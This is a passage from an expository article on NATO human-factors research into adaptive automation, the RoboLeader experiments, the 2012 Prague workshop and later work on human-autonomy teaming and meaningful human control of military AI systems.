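4. It measures again to find out whether the change helped.

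If two aircraft report contacts at the same time and the operator leaves a fuel warning unanswered, the software might remove some routine readings from the screen, repeat the warning through the headphones and take over position reports until the operator has caught up.

The second step is probably the least certain. An operator who has not touched the controls for half a minute may be overloaded, bored or thinking, and each calls for a different response.

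Repeated measurement can also make the system unstable. Suppose the software rates the operator's workload from 0 to 100 and takes over position reports when the rating reaches 80. This lowers the rating to 70, so the software hands the reports back, the rating climbs to 80 again, and the operator's job changes every few seconds. A designer can prevent this by having the software return the reports only when the rating falls below 50, but the operator then keeps the help for longer than necessary.

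The best Canadian evidence comes from an earlier experiment that tested an adaptive interface with eight crews, 24 people in all. With the interface, they finished critical tasks faster and had a lower workload and better situation awareness. The last result is encouraging because automation often reduces situation awareness when it lowers workload. But crew members affect one another's work, so any measure of a whole crew has a sample of eight, not 24. It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the interface adapting and how much from extra help that a station could provide all the time.

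OmniSense had no such results. Its researchers wrote in their chapter that data collection had not begun, but the group wrote in the report's conclusions that the project "showed the efficacy" of the display. The chapter is more reliable because the people responsible for the data wrote it. NATO's programme for the closing workshop in Prague lists a presentation of OmniSense by Geoff Ho, but a presentation is not evidence that operators do better with the display.

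The researchers also recognised that an adaptive display may hide information the operator needs. If the software removes the fuel readings to make room for a camera picture, the operator may plan a detour that the aircraft lacks the fuel to finish. Such errors are hard to notice because everything still on the screen is correct.

A further risk of adaptive automation is that it repeatedly hands work back to operators whose manual skills may have declined. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review co-written by two of the researchers behind the American RoboLeader project, describes an experiment by Manzey and others with fault-diagnosis software that was occasionally wrong. The software helped people to find faults and answer messages at the same time, but about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Those who had used the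 highest level of automation did worse when they had to return to manual work. Manzey and colleagues recommended medium levels of automation where people need to keep their manual skills.

### An assistant for a helicopter crew

In the German demonstration, a helicopter crew directed uninhabited aircraft as part of its own mission. Assistant software compared what the crew was doing with what the mission required and adjusted how much help it gave.

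The assistant intervenes in stages. It stays silent while the crew is working on the most urgent task. If the crew is busy with something else, it directs their attention to the urgent task. If the crew still cannot cope, it simplifies the task, and it takes the task over only as a last resort.

Suppose the helicopter is approaching a landing site that no aircraft has inspected. The assistant first displays a reminder. If the crew is busy with a radio call, the assistant prepares an order for the nearest aircraft, and the crew only has to approve it. If the helicopter is almost there and nobody has responded, the assistant sends the aircraft. The assistant starts with a reminder because it may be wrong, and an unnecessary reminder takes only a second or two of the crew's time. An unnecessary order could send an aircraft away from where the crew wanted it.

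Adaptive automation depends on recognising when the operator is overloaded. In the technical evaluation that NATO published with the workshop, Hendrik-Jan van Veen of TNO described an elaborate workload model that combined estimates with measurements to redistribute tasks during the mission. MUSCIT and the American surface vessels also allowed a flexible division of tasks, but their operators took control themselves whenever they had time or felt the need.

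An overloaded operator may not notice the overload, or may have no attention to spare for changing the settings. Software that changes them unprompted avoids this problem but can leave the crew unsure who is doing what. The German stages are a reasonable answer, since the early ones leave the decision with the crew. The workshop's participants voted to give the project their award for scientific achievement.

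The French and Portuguese projects set the division of work during mission preparation, so neither could respond to a sudden increase in workload as the German assistant could. The French project shared authority between operator and automation through predefined modes. It found no overall change in performance, but it had too few participants to settle the matter. The Portuguese project distributed workload among several operators and chose the control consoles according to the number of aircraft.

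### RoboLeader and two kinds of mistake

RoboLeader was a software agent that acted as an intermediary between the operator and a team of ground robots. It helped coordinate the robots and proposed route changes, so the operator did not have to work out each change separately.

The idea had some earlier support. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Stubbs and others in which a "robot proxy" helped people plan a simulated exploration and supervised the less autonomous robots. People with the proxy felt that they were collaborating more, understood the robots' abilities better and explored more efficiently. But the proxy also did some of the work, so the experiment does not prove that a more team-like relationship caused the improvement.

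The RoboLeader experiments compared the effects of false alarms, in which an agent of this kind reports a problem that does not exist, and misses, in which it fails to report a real one. Operators coped better with false alarms than with misses.

Earlier research had tended to find false alarms more harmful than misses. After enough false alarms, people respond slowly to every alarm or ignore even the true ones. The RoboLeader results probably differed because operators could quickly check an alarm against a map, whereas those who expected misses had to keep searching the map themselves, which took their eyes off the robots' video.

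A rough calculation shows that either false alarms or the fear of misses could take more of the operator's time. Suppose an agent raises eight false alarms in ten minutes and the operator needs 5 seconds to dismiss each, for a total of 40 seconds. An operator who instead fears misses and looks over the map for 3 seconds out of every 15 spends 120 seconds on it, three times as long. But if each alarm takes 20 seconds to check, perhaps because the operator has to move a camera, the false alarms take 160 seconds, which is longer than the time spent looking over the map.

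A designer should therefore be wary of any general rule about which error is worse. It may be acceptable to let an agent raise more false alarms if the station shows the evidence beside each one. However, the calculation leaves out the consequences of the errors, and missing a minefield is much worse than losing time.

### What the Prague workshop concluded

About 50 researchers attended the Prague workshop, HFM-217, from 8 to 10 May 2012. Draper chaired it, van Breda was vice-chair, and thirteen of HFM-170's demonstrators formed its core. There were thirteen rather than fifteen because the programme had one entry for Sweden's two projects and two for Canada's three.

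Van Veen sorted the demonstrators by when the division of work was decided (during design, mission preparation or the mission itself) and by what the decision depended on, such as the type of task or the operator's workload. All thirteen supposedly fitted this scheme, although the printed diagram labels only eleven, omitting OmniSense and the British project.

Van Veen found that the teams had given "limited systematic attention" to why they chose one division of work over another. Engineers needed models that would help them weigh cost, performance, acceptance and reliability. They could use the group's seven-dimension model to describe a division of work, but not to choose one. Van Veen belonged to the workshop's programme committee and worked at the same institute as van Breda, so the criticism came from a friendly source, which makes it more convincing.

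The workshop also revealed gaps in the choice of projects. All the demonstrators concerned the operator's workplace and involved either positioning vehicles or observing. Van Veen pointed out that soldiers on the ground may meet a vehicle whose supervisor is far away, and that supervising weapons raises questions that do not arise with cameras.

Van Veen's other main conclusion was that the difference between an uninhabited vehicle and any other automated process would fade, so researchers should turn from supervising vehicles to the "reciprocal interaction" between people and automation. Each side would need some information about the other. A commander should know whether a robotic fuel convoy can complete its mission unaided, and a decision aid should have an estimate of what the commander already knows. Van Veen still wanted the automation to operate under "user sovereignty", which leaves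 the final authority with a person.

The idea of a machine as a crew member predates 2012. Van Veen traced the organisers' history to conferences on a "Human-Electronic Crew" in 1988, and Chen and colleagues wrote about "human-agent teaming" in 2010. HFM-170 did not originate the idea, but it may have helped bring it into later NATO work.

### The later NATO groups

NATO's Human Factors and Medicine Panel continued to work on related subjects, but this overlap is weak evidence that any later group used HFM-170's results.

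| Activity | Date | Subject | Connection with HFM-170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFM-217 | May 2012 | Supervisory control of multiple uninhabited systems | Direct: shared organisers and demonstrations |
| HFM-247 | 2010s | Human-autonomy teaming | Similar ideas about changing the division of work |
| HFM-300 | 2018 | Symposium on human-autonomy teaming | Similar subject |
| HFM-322 | In NATO's highlights for 2021 | Meaningful human control of AI-based systems | Overlapping concern with human authority |
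| HFM-330 | Report released January 2026 | Human systems integration for meaningful human control | Overlapping concern with human authority |
| HFM-377 | 2024 | Meaningful human control in information warfare | Indirect: one paper reuses HFM-330's work, another studies several operators with several aircraft |
| HFM-SCI-ET-219 | Undated | Human-swarm interaction | Similar subject |

HFM-247 came closest to HFM-170's interest in adaptation. *Human-Autonomy Teaming: Supporting Dynamically Adjustable Collaboration*, a NASA presentation to the group, describes automation that communicates in a more human, goal-directed way and gives the reasons for its recommendations. This is meant to help operators judge when to trust the automation, so that they can concentrate their supervision where it is needed.

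For example, an automated planner might recommend the third of four aircraft and explain that it has the most fuel. An operator who knows that this aircraft has a faulty camera can then reject the choice. Without the explanation, the operator has to check the whole plan or accept it blindly. Under delegation, information goes mainly from the operator to the automation, as orders and limits. The NASA work put more emphasis on the information the automation gives the operator, but it kept supervision as part of the operator's job.

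Later groups turned to meaningful human control, the requirement that people understand and influence a system enough to be responsible for what it does. NATO's Science and Technology Organization listed HFM-322 under this subject in its 2021 highlights. HFM-330 followed with *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, which NATO released on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

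There is broad agreement that such control is necessary, but much less on what it involves. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* explains that the members of HFM-330 regarded control as part of a complex system of people and technology, not as a simple attribute. For example, an operator with two seconds to press an "approve" button and no picture of the target has formal authority but little real control. The same button may be adequate if the operator has a minute, a clear picture and the training to judge it.

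*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a contribution to the 2024 Amsterdam symposium, HFM-377, draws on four years of work by HFM-330. It shows that later groups built on one another, but it is not evidence of a link to HFM-170. Twelve years after Prague, researchers were still looking for ways to measure the relationship between people and automation. *Team Metrics* (2024), from the same symposium, deals with several people controlling several uninhabited aircraft and calls for measures of teaming, coordination and readiness. In its summary of the symposium, NATO STO recommended developing robust ways to measure meaningful human control.

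TNO, where van Breda and van Veen worked, also provides some continuity. Jurriaan van Diggelen, another TNO researcher, chairs several NATO groups on meaningful human control. *Designing by Degree* (2026), by van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues at TNO, combines levels of automation with team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of how people and machines share work. HFM-170's ideas could have passed through the institute, but levels of automation were in wide use long before the group met, so their reappearance does not establish that link.

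The link is weaker still for the exploratory team on swarms. The Royal Military Academy's *HFM-SCI-ET-219* lists the team's members, none of whom sat on the Prague workshop's programme committee or presented a demonstration there. The earlier French swarm project covered a similar subject, but that alone doesn't establish a link.

### From supervisor to teammate

HFM-170 aimed to let one person direct more vehicles. Chen and colleagues, following Sheridan, divide a supervisor's work into planning, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. The human does all five, but in a team the automation also does some of them, such as monitoring the human. The German assistant monitored its crew and could intervene, so it already had part of the role that later researchers gave to a teammate. The aim accordingly shifted from increasing the number of vehicles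 per person towards improving how well people and automation perform together.

The main argument for moving from supervision to teaming is that automation has improved. Chiou and Lee argue in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that increasingly capable and interactive AI has challenged the older model, in which a person supervises a machine that performs a well-defined task well. A supervisor can check an autopilot against a known route, but software that chooses among several reasonable plans is much harder to check unless it can also explain its choice and take account of what the person knows.

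One objection to treating autonomous systems as teammates is that the evidence is limited. O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2022), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, reviewed 76 empirical studies and found that researchers still knew little about what makes such teams succeed. The word "teammate" may also encourage people to trust a system more than is warranted. Lyons and colleagues (2021), in their own *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe situations in which a pilot's life depends on a sophisticated system. But such dependence does not make the system a teammate, since a pilot's life may also depend on an ejection seat.

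A more serious objection concerns responsibility. A human teammate can refuse an order and answer for a mistake, whereas software cannot be punished or held to account in any ordinary sense. If a crew and its assistant jointly choose the wrong target, calling them a team does not settle who is responsible and may make the question easier to avoid.

The new term may also have changed less than it appears to. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* uses "human-machine teaming" to mean allocating functions between people and AI as the task requires, which HFM-170's members were already trying to describe in 2008. The idea of a "teammate" is helpful for designing what information a person and a machine exchange, but poor for deciding who has authority. Even if the German assistant's explanations were perfect, somebody would still have to decide whether it may redirect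 an aircraft without the crew's approval.
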